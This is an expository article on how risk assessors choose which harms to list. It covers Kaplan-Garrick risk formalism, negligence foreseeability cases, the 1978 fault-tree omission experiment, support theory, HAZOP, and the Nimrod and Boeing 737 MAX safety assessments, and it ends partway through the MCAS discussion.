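# Selective risk enumeration: how assessors choose which harms to count

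## How a risk assessment decides what to count

A risk assessment is a structured study of what could go wrong with an activity or product, how likely each mishap is, and how much damage it would do. Aircraft makers, oil companies, nuclear operators, social media platforms and AI developers all carry them out, often because the law requires it. Every assessment rests on a list of harms, and selective risk enumeration is the practice of including some harms and leaving out others, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The assessor is often the company or agency behind the project, so the people who write the list may also have to pay for the harms on it.

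### The stages, and the value of a missing row

ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, sets out the usual order of work. ISO (2007), a committee draft circulated for comment before the first edition, divided assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. The assessor lists the risks, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, and compares those estimates with a standard of what is acceptable. Treatment follows, in which the assessor chooses measures to reduce the unacceptable risks. ISO (2007) called thorough identification "critical" because a risk missed at that stage "is excluded from further analysis". The wording has changed since, but identification still comes before analysis in the second edition (ISO, 2018).

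Two American engineers gave the list its standard mathematical form. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Each answer is a row with a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

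In practice many assessors boil the table down to one number, the expected damage, by multiplying probability by severity in each row and adding up the results:

total risk = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked reducing risk to a sum of probability times damage because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to keep the full curve of probabilities against damage. A scenario left out of the table's N rows adds nothing to either the sum or the curve, just as if the assessor had entered a zero for it. But nobody has to defend that zero, because it was never written down.

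At a hypothetical factory that stores solvent, the assessor lists a fire and a ruptured tank but does not think of solvent seeping through the floor into the groundwater.

| Harm | Chance per year | Damage | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 in 100 | £10 million | £100,000 |
| Ruptured tank | 1 in 1,000 | £50 million | £50,000 |
| Seepage (not listed) | 1 in 2 | £1 million | £500,000 |

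The assessment gives a total of £150,000 a year, but the true figure is £650,000. If the owner buys sprinklers that halve the risk of fire, the assessed total falls by a third, while the true total falls by less than 8 per cent. Better data on fires would not correct the error, and neither would a stricter standard of acceptability, because everyone at the later stages works only with the rows they receive. The assessors can correct it only by returning to the first stage, and nothing in the table shows that they need to.

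Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the first large American analysis of nuclear accidents, argued that the list of possible accidents is endless, that any written list is therefore incomplete, and that the scenarios to worry about are those nobody has thought of. The engineers Kaplan and Garrick agreed but noted that the same objection applies to whatever might be built instead of a reactor. They added a row to the list, called "other", for every scenario not yet imagined. An analyst can then ask what probability to assign to that row, and has at least one piece of evidence, which is that none of those scenarios has happened yet.

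Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, worked out how to fill in that row for spacecraft. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, they report, analysts had identified only a small fraction of the risk that later came to light. They start from a judgement about the total probability of failure, P_T, based on the record of similar machines, and compare it with the probability from known causes, P_K. If known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

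P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If the chance of failure is 10 per cent from known causes and 30 per cent overall, the chance from unknown causes is about 22 per cent. This method requires a track record and agreement on which outcome to count, in this case the loss of the crew. Launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 flights, so an estimate of one in 5,000 has probably left something out. An "other" row for causes of a crash doesn't cover a kind of damage that nobody set out to measure, and a study of fires and ruptures would still omit the seepage. Looking back on the field decades later, Garrick still named incompleteness as the criticism that stood out above all others.

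### Fixed, open and mixed lists

Lawmakers and regulators can influence which risks an assessment covers by requiring a fixed, open or mixed list. A fixed list names in advance all the harms that every assessment must cover. An open list requires the assessor to find all risks that meet a general description, such as "reasonably foreseeable". A mixed list names some risks and also requires the assessor to look for others. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, gives an example of required risks. The Biden administration's guidance on federal agencies' use of AI named a set of high-level risks that agencies had to address, whereas other frameworks leave regulated bodies to identify the risks themselves.

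A fixed list of harms stops the assessor from dropping an awkward item and lets an outsider check coverage line by line. But a harm overlooked when the list was written will be missing from every assessment until somebody amends the list. An open list can take in new harms, but the assessor decides how hard to look, and a critic who suspects a gap has to show that a competent assessor would have found the missing harm. Even honest assessors will disagree about which harms should have been found. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) notes that different methods of identification can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. A mixed list, which requires some items and leaves room for others, ought to combine the advantages of both, provided assessors do not treat the required items as the whole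 job.

### How a harm drops out

Assessors do much of the selecting before they start listing harms. Under the ISO draft, the assessor begins by "establishing the context", which means deciding which activities and places the study covers, over what period, how to measure consequences, what level of risk is acceptable, and whether to consider risks in combination. Any of these decisions can become an inclusion test, a condition that a harm must meet to be listed, and the seepage from the imaginary factory can fail all of these tests.

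A scope boundary is the line beyond which an assessment does not count effects. If the study stops at the factory fence, it leaves out a poisoned well a mile away, and a similar boundary can exclude whatever customers later do with a product. A time horizon excludes harms in the same way, so a five-year study misses contamination that takes ten years to reach the well. The assessor may also leave groundwater to the environmental team or to the authorities who enforce water law, which is sensible if the other party has accepted the task. If each assumes that the other has accepted it, nobody assesses the harm. This happens most easily when each team sees only a small share of the harm.

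Other tests concern the harm itself. A severity threshold of £5 million per incident excludes the seepage, even though seepage is the factory's largest expected loss. Any threshold per incident or per person is most likely to exclude diffuse harm, which is small for each person or event and large only in total. Requiring harm to come from a single event likewise excludes slow harm, which builds up over months or years rather than happening at one moment. This requirement may come only from habitual phrasing. VMIA, the insurer of the Australian state of Victoria, opens its guide to risk assessment by asking "What's the event that, if it happened, could affect your objectives?" The seepage did not happen on any particular day, so an assessor answering that question could miss it. The Knight Institute's essay describes a similar gap in chatbot safety, where developers built guardrails to stop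 individual forbidden outputs while some users were harmed through long conversations, over which the models' safety training becomes less effective.

A requirement that risks be measurable is easier to defend, because an assessor who cannot measure a risk cannot tell whether a remedy works. But applying it at the outset favours sudden and concentrated harms, because data on slow harms arrive late and diffuse harms are hard to distinguish from the background rate without large samples. Companies may combine several such tests. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it.

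An assessor can also miss a harm by dividing it into parts that are each too small to count. Suppose the solvent escapes through fifty drains, each causing £10,000 of expected damage a year, and the rules let the assessor ignore anything under £25,000. The assessor can follow the rules for every drain and still leave out £500,000 of expected damage a year. The Knight Institute's essay describes the same problem in AI governance, where each company examines the component it builds and nobody examines how the components interact. The essay compares this to the response to Hurricane Katrina. Engineers afterwards built a $14.5 billion system of flood defences, but weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

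### What "reasonably foreseeable" means

Open lists usually borrow their general description from the law of negligence, the rules on when a careless person must pay for damage. In *Re Polemis*, an English decision of 1921, the court held that a careless person must pay for all the direct consequences, however surprising. Stevedores had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour and burned the ship. The charterers were liable although nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark.

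The Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), a case about another fire. The ship *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, which caught fire and damaged a dock. The trial judge found that the defendant "could not reasonably be expected to have known" that furnace oil would burn on water. Viscount Simonds held that liability depends on "the foresight of the reasonable man", and the dock's owners lost their claim in negligence. A foreseeable risk is therefore one that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated, though the exact test differs from law to law.

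Five years later, the same court heard a second case about the same fire and reached a different result. The new claimants owned two ships that had burned. This time, according to the findings printed in H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, the trial judge accepted that the ship's officers would have seen fire as possible, but only "in very exceptional circumstances", and he ruled for the defendants. The Privy Council reversed him in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*. Lord Reid reasoned that a sensible person ignores a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. There was no such reason here, because the discharge was an offence, wasted valuable oil and would have cost nothing to stop.

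What counts as foreseeable depends on who looks for evidence and what they look for. The oil was equally flammable in both Wagon Mound cases, but the evidence differed. In the first trial, the dock's owners insisted that the spill must have been petrol because furnace oil would not have caught fire. In the second, as *The Wagon Mound No.2* records, the court concluded that a ship's engineer ought to have known that such oil can burn on water, and probably that it had done so before.

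An assessor still has to decide whose foresight counts, since a factory supervisor, a chemist and a hydrologist would write three different lists. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that AI developers are best placed to foresee harmful behaviour, because they can test for it, but have the least incentive to do so, because ignorance makes a better defence. The assessor must also decide how much to search. A judge starts from one known harm and asks whether somebody should have foreseen it, but an assessor has no such harm to start from and could go on searching indefinitely. Carmakers have a partial answer, since by the Knight Institute's account they must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even where the contract forbids it.

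Lord Reid distinguished a "real risk" from a "mere possibility" without giving a probability for either. In a later Australian case, *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*, Mason J said that a court first decides whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of injury, and only then weighs the risk's size and likelihood against the expense and trouble of acting. Many inclusion tests combine these steps. An assessor who leaves out a harm because it looks improbable or expensive to treat is making the second decision but presenting it as the first.

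Diffuse and slow harms fare badly on all of these points. The leading English example closely resembles the imaginary factory. For years, workers at a tannery near Cambridge spilled small amounts of a chlorinated solvent onto a concrete floor. The solvent sank into the chalk below and travelled to a water company's borehole. The spills ended in 1976, tests revealed the contamination in 1983, and the company spent about £1 million on a new source of water, Estates Gazette reported. According to the House of Lords judgment in *Cambridge Water Company*, published on judy.legal, at least 3,200 litres had escaped, but a reasonable supervisor at the time would not have foreseen that repeated small spills could pollute the water. The tannery won in 1993 because its liability depended on what such a supervisor would have foreseen. He would have seen only one small spill at a time and had no reason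 to look for a borehole.

Probability also misleads, because the same risk can be far-fetched or close to certain depending on whether the assessor asks about one user or all of them. Suppose a product has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring any given user. The danger to each user is remote enough to dismiss, but with ten million users, we would expect about a hundred injuries, and the chance that nobody gets hurt is practically nil. Mason J's test allows the assessor to ask about all users, because it covers injury to "a class of persons including the plaintiff", but a company that words its own test need not follow him.

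### The case for a short list

Selecting risks can still be justified. If the list of possible scenarios is endless, every assessor must stop somewhere, and there are good reasons to stop early. The textbook chapter *Risk Identification* warns that listing as many risks as possible "can be a mistake", and says the skill lies in finding the right ones at a level of detail that permits analysis. A team with 400 hours can give 20 hours each to 20 risks or two hours each to 200. If one of those risks could kill hundreds of people, two hours is too little. A board that receives 200 entries may also give the most serious ones no more thought than the rest. The ISO drafters wanted a "proportionate response", and worried that over-reaction to risk would block legitimate activity and distort spending.

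This is a strong argument for spending more effort on some risks than on others, but a weaker one for not mentioning the risks left out. To rank a harm as minor, an assessor must first identify it and form a rough idea of its probability and total size. The assessor can then record the decision in a line or two as a documented exclusion, a written statement that they considered the risk and left it out, with the reason. Nuclear regulation goes further. Under guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a hazard missing from a plant's model counts as a source of uncertainty in the result, and the operator can address it with a bounding analysis, which is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how much the missing hazard could matter.

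### Telling one kind of omission from another

Assessors may leave a harm off a list because they didn't know about it, because their method didn't cover it, because they gave it low priority, or for strategic reasons. The finished document often looks the same in each case, so investigators need other evidence to determine why the harm was omitted.

Ignorance means that the assessor did not know of the harm. The science published at the time, the accidents on record and the harms listed by comparable assessors will show whether anyone in that position would have known. The tannery's supervisor could not have been expected to know. Missing a harm that appears in every trade manual is neglect, which is different from concealment.

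An omission of method occurs when people know of a harm but their procedure has no place for it. A draft of the NRC's nuclear guidance separates phenomena that nobody has recognised from factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed way to model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "unknown knowns" for AI risks that blind spots in the assessment method hide. The telltale sign of an omission of method is that unrelated assessors using the same tool leave the same gap, and a different tool exposes it.

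An assessor who sets priorities properly leaves a record, dated before the results came in, that gives a rough estimate, a reason, and a threshold applied to cheap and expensive risks alike. Without this record, an outsider cannot tell whether a priority is defensible or merely convenient. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current AI assessments often rest on undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most.

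Strategic omission is the most serious charge and needs the most proof. The assessor must have known of the risk and left it out because counting it would be costly. Internal test results or correspondence can establish the knowledge. Timing may indicate the motive, for instance when a company raises a threshold just after one of its products has crossed it. Savings alone prove little, because omissions caused by ignorance or method save money too. Intent is harder to prove in large organisations. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, quoted in the Knight Institute's essay, found that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want, so some employees know of a harm that the people compiling the list never hear about. Investigators also cannot rely on reviewers to notice omissions, because people who read an incomplete list tend to underestimate how much is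 missing. Researchers showed this in a classic 1970s experiment with fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure.

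## An experiment on what people miss when a list is incomplete

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the experiment as "Fault trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation". They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, removed half of the main branches from the version some people saw, and checked whether those people accounted for the missing reasons. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) described the results again in *Facts vs. Fears*, alongside related work on how people judge danger.

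### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome and works backwards to the events that could bring it about. The analyst joins the events with logical gates. Below an OR gate, any one event is enough to cause the outcome, and below an AND gate, all of them must happen together. If the events are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

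AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a pump stops if its motor fails (a 1 per cent chance) or its power supply fails (a 2 per cent chance). The tree gives a 2.98 per cent chance that the pump stops. If the analyst has overlooked a blocked inlet with a 3 per cent chance, the true figure is 5.89 per cent. Leaving out a branch below an OR gate always makes the outcome look less likely, and a list of harms behaves like an OR gate. Below an AND gate, the omission makes the outcome look more likely, because the analyst has forgotten a condition that must also be met.

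Slovic and colleagues reproduce a tree diagram of how radioactive waste buried in a salt deposit might escape. Groundwater might carry the waste out after an earth fault, accidental drilling or a badly sealed shaft, while a large meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcano might release it directly. They point out that somebody "relying on educated intuition" had to choose the branches, even though the diagram looks objective.

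### The car that would not start

The car tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. More specific causes, like corroded terminals, were listed under them. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch. They warned the students in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

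Ninety-three students saw the full tree. They put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other" and 39 per cent under starting, ignition and mischief combined. Another 29 students saw a pruned tree without those three branches, so failures such as a faulty starter motor now belonged under "other". If these students had judged failures as the first group did, they would have put 46.8 per cent (7.8 plus 39) under "other", but they put 14 per cent there. A further 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and the researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average.

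| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on full tree | "Other" on pruned tree | "Other" if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment therefore measures whether people adjust for a gap, but it doesn't measure whether their estimates about cars were right.

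Even the near-doubling of "other" in the first row overstates how much the students noticed. The shares had to add up to 100 per cent, so removing three branches raised the remaining shares. A student who forgot about starting, ignition and mischief, and kept everything else in proportion, would have raised "other" from 7.8 to 12.8 per cent, only slightly below the actual answer.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the missing branches. That seems a little harsh. Judging by the figures from the thirteen mechanics who saw the full tree, mechanics who completely forgot the missing branches would have put "other" at 9.7 per cent. Those with the pruned tree gave more than twice that, so they had evidently remembered something. They still fell far short of 44 per cent, even though they dealt with the subject every working day. The groups were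 too small for the exact size of their advantage over lay people to mean much.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. An incomplete list can therefore mislead a reader about the size of the total risk as well as its make-up.

### Why "other" stays small

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge things as common when examples come easily to mind. A student who sees "battery" on the page thinks of flat batteries but has no prompt to think of a faulty starter motor. Another explanation is that it is unclear where a missing cause belongs. A student may remember the starter motor but file it under "battery", since both are electrical. The low figure for "other" would then partly reflect labelling rather than forgetting. People may also trust the diagram and assume that whoever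 drew it included everything important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three. They varied how credible the cover story was, had people produce causes of a fault themselves, and separately had people sort causes into categories. They found that availability was the broad problem. Any ambiguity that a tree's designer could not remove from the causes or categories made the problem worse. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

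Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, later attributed the error to the number of categories. They propose that people start by giving every category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. For example, people asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week think of two possibilities, so their estimates drift towards one half. If they are asked which day will be hottest, they think of seven possibilities, and their estimates drift towards one seventh. A recent replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

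Equal shares cannot fully explain the results of the car experiment. A pruned tree had four categories, so "other" would start at 25 per cent. People who started there and moved too little towards 47 or 61 per cent would still end up above 25, but all three groups ended below it. They must have been adjusting towards a figure that was itself too low, which suggests that many of the missing causes had not come to mind. Fox and Clemen argue that the older explanations do not fully account for the effects they found either. More than one mechanism is probably at work.

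The explanations call for different remedies. Clearer definitions would reduce ambiguity but would not help anyone remember a missing cause. If the number of categories matters, whoever lays out the list can shift the estimates without adding or removing any risks. Splitting "fire" into electrical fires, chemical fires and arson gives fire three starting shares instead of one, while merging several awkward harms into a single row leaves them with one starting share between them.

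In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen also found that people with more knowledge were less biased, although leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes drawing up such categories, still showed some bias.

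### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

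P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support. Breaking a description into its parts, which the theory calls unpacking, usually increases its support. People give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than that the person died of "natural causes", though the two phrases cover exactly the same deaths.

Only the ratios of support matter, so we can use the students' answers on the full tree as support values. Battery has 26.4, fuel 19.3 and engine 7.6, which makes 53.3. The remaining causes, unpacked into starting, ignition, mischief and "other", have a total support of 46.8. Their judged share is 46.8 / (53.3 + 46.8), or about 47 per cent. The pruned tree packs these same causes into "other", which received 14 per cent. Solving s / (53.3 + s) = 0.14 gives a support of about 8.7, so packing the causes together removed more than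 four fifths of their support.

We can check this against the other answers. If support for the three visible branches stayed the same, their shares on the pruned tree should be 26.4, 19.3 and 7.6 divided by 62, which is 43, 31 and 12 per cent. The students' answers match these figures when rounded to whole numbers, so the share that should have gone to "other" went to the visible branches in proportion to their size.

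Tversky and Koehler tested whether people simply take a detailed description as a hint from the experimenter. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could suppose that the experimenter had picked the number for a reason, yet the estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100 per cent. *Support Theory* also reports that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. The car experiment asked for frequencies, so its design did not make the bias especially easy to find.

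### The branches that people tend to forget

The researchers chose which branches to remove from the car tree, but in a real assessment the gaps depend on what the assessors think of. Other research by the same group suggests which harms assessors will tend to miss. The researchers told people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate deaths from 40 other causes. People estimated 564 deaths from tornadoes, when the actual figure was about 99, and 1,476 from diabetes, when it was nearly 39,000. Some of this error comes from a general habit of overestimating rare causes and underestimating common ones, but that habit doesn't explain why people ranked homicide above diabetes, which killed about twice as many. The causes they underestimated tended to be undramatic, to kill one person at a time, and to be common in non-fatal form, much like diffuse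 harms.

News coverage had the same slant. In two American newspapers, articles about accidents outnumbered articles about disease by more than three to one, although disease killed about 16 times as many people. Coverage and public estimates matched closely, but Slovic and colleagues caution that either could have influenced the other.

Their examples of oversights by experts include some sudden failures. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core because the cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. The list also includes slow harm from coal power. People had long counted accidents to miners, but they were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. These anecdotes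 were picked with hindsight, so we cannot use them to estimate how often experts miss each kind of harm.

### HAZOP and the problem of counting what is missing

Engineers supplement memory with methods such as the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a plant's drawings section by section and applies a set of guide words to each one. For a pipe carrying cooling water, "no", "less", "more" and "reverse" give no flow, too little flow, too much flow and backward flow. The team then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. In the terms of support theory, the team uses the guide words to unpack "something goes wrong with the water" into parts that people can think about one at a time.

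The prompts help most with the kind of problem they describe. A HAZOP team looks for departures from what the designers intended, so even a thorough team can miss a harm that the plant causes while running as designed, such as a permitted discharge that builds up in a river over twenty years.

Measuring how much a method misses is awkward, since nobody has the complete list to compare it with. One approach is to wait for accidents and see how many were on the original list, as engineers could eventually do with the Space Shuttle. Another is to give the same plant to two teams that don't confer, and to borrow a formula that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m hazards appear on both lists, the estimated total is

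N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 of those hazards are on both lists. The estimated total is 60. Together the teams found 50 different hazards, so about ten remain unlisted, and the team that found 40 would have missed a third of the total on its own.

The formula assumes that a hazard found by one team is as likely as any other to be found by the second. Real teams break this assumption because they have similar training and use the same guide words, and because some hazards are obvious to everybody. This increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimated total too low. In the extreme case, two teams with identical blind spots produce identical lists, and the formula gives an estimate of zero missing hazards. A useful comparison needs teams with different methods, or at least different professions.

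### Catch-all rows and the question of motive

The students had an "other" row and a warning that the list might be incomplete, but neither helped much. A regulator who relies on a catch-all clause should expect assessors to give it too little weight, even when they are honest and know the subject.

Everett and Dezfuli's method for spacecraft avoids this problem by starting from the record of total failures, but engineers do not always use such a record when they have one. When Slovic and colleagues were writing, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams.

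The experiment is a less direct guide to laws that require an assessor to look for further risks, because the students only had to estimate how much was missing, without naming it. A person who has to write down five more reasons why a car won't start may well think of the starter motor. The findings on availability do suggest doing that search before opening the official list, so that the printed categories don't draw attention away from other risks.

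The students and mechanics gave a low figure for "other" even though they had nothing to gain from it. A company that puts 5 per cent in its "other" row, or whose reviewers pass a list with large gaps, may be making the same mistake, so the low figure is not evidence of concealment. It does not rule out concealment either. The researchers pruned the car tree on purpose, and the students would have given the same answers if the branches had been lost by accident.

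## Two aircraft safety assessments: the Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

Assessors can also neglect a harm they have listed. Aviation engineers sort hazards into classes that determine how much they must do about each one, so a hazard in too mild a class may get no more attention than one nobody thought of. Assessors chose too mild a class for a fire risk in the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, and for a hazard from flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The resulting crashes killed 360 people on board.

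### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *MASSC Issue 3*, a Ministry of Defence manual for British military engineers, describes a safety case as consisting of claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim might be that an aircraft is safe to fly on sea patrols. A narrower claim supporting it might be that leaking fuel cannot reach a hot surface. Engineers support each narrower claim with drawings, test results, inspections or service records, and explain why that evidence is enough. Some AI companies now write safety cases for their models.

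A safety assessment draws on a hazard log, a register of everything the team thinks could go wrong. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, each entry shows how the team evaluated the hazard and how much risk remains. The entry stays open until the team has finished with it, and it ends with either a recommendation for further work or a formal acceptance of the risk, with reasons. The procedure was much the same when the Nimrod was flying. The ministry's *SMP11* (2007) required teams to start the log as early as possible and review it regularly.

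To evaluate a hazard, the team chooses a severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and a probability, from frequent to improbable. A grid then gives the class of risk for each combination. If everyone agrees that a fuel fire would destroy the aircraft, the class depends only on the probability. The team will probably have to redesign something if it calls the fire "occasional", but it may be able to accept the risk as tolerable if it calls the fire "improbable" and has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

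The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, attaches numbers to its classes.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins and noticeably more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, perhaps a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
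| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Engineers must therefore provide a backup, such as a second sensor, if they rate a failure as catastrophic, but may not have to if they rate the same failure as major.

The last stage is sign-off. Ministry of Defence guidance has separate steps for reviewing the safety case report, approving it inside and outside the project, and obtaining regulators' endorsement. Each person who signs is supposed to check the report afresh, but can instead assume that someone else has read it, as several signatories did on the Nimrod.

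### The Nimrod fire

Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The RAF's Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had either overflowed during refuelling or leaked from the pipework, then ignited on an exposed part of a hot-air duct (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The fire started in a compartment that had no fire protection and that the crew could not reach, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech by the judge who had investigated the accident (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

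*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the government's independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to three design decisions made over twenty years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* dates them to 1969, 1979 and 1989. The original designers installed a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so that crews could shut down engines on patrol and restart them. The duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where fuel could collect, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Later engineers added a second hot-air duct and then equipment for refuelling in flight. The safety case, begun in 2001, was a chance to examine all three decisions together.

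BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. Its engineers worked through the aircraft zone by zone, listing the hazards in each and then assessing them. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third phase, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The London Review of Books reported that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

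The engineers listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 as H73, a fire involving the hot-air ducts. But BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two shares overlap because a hazard could be both, as H73 was. The ministry's team then had to deal with the unresolved hazards, and it classified H73 as "Tolerable".

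The low risk class came from the probability rating, since nobody could have thought a fire there would be mild. The team's leader, whom Army Technology identified as Baber, told the inquest that the assessors had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He said they should have graded it as more likely, which would have led to further action. He also called it a "fundamental design flaw" to put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe.

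Haddon-Cave found that each party accepted the result for a different reason. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ supported the work without having read the reports at all. All of this rested on a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork.

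A long record without an accident is evidence of safety, but it supports a weaker conclusion than those involved supposed. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular accident, a standard statistical rule implies only that the true rate is probably below one in 100,000 hours. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, but the Nimrods were ageing, the ministry kept postponing their retirement, and crews were flying them hard over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. There was also a more specific warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, while the safety case was still under way.

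The Review's findings of fault are not legal verdicts, because it was not a court or a public inquiry with statutory powers. It makes a serious allegation that BAE concealed the unfinished state of the work, but Haddon-Cave did not find that BAE's engineers understood how dangerous the duct was and hid it. He described incompetence and complacency, in a ministry preoccupied with reorganisation and savings targets. In the chapter reproduced as UKMAMSOBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, he concluded that safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". The evidence therefore points to neglect of the fire hazard rather than concealment of it.

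### MCAS and the four-second assumption

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to fit its existing 737 with larger engines. The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. When the nose was already pointing steeply upwards, this new position tended to make it rise further, which could lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. To counter this, the engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

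MCAS depended on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Every 737 MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Five months later, false sensor data triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

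The most detailed public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, so its judgements come from one party, but it quotes extensively from Boeing's records and other investigations.

Boeing had listed the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it should not, and rated it a major failure in normal flight and a hazardous one during a tight, high-speed turn. Neither rating was severe enough to require a second sensor. For both ratings, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew about, and would respond within about four seconds.

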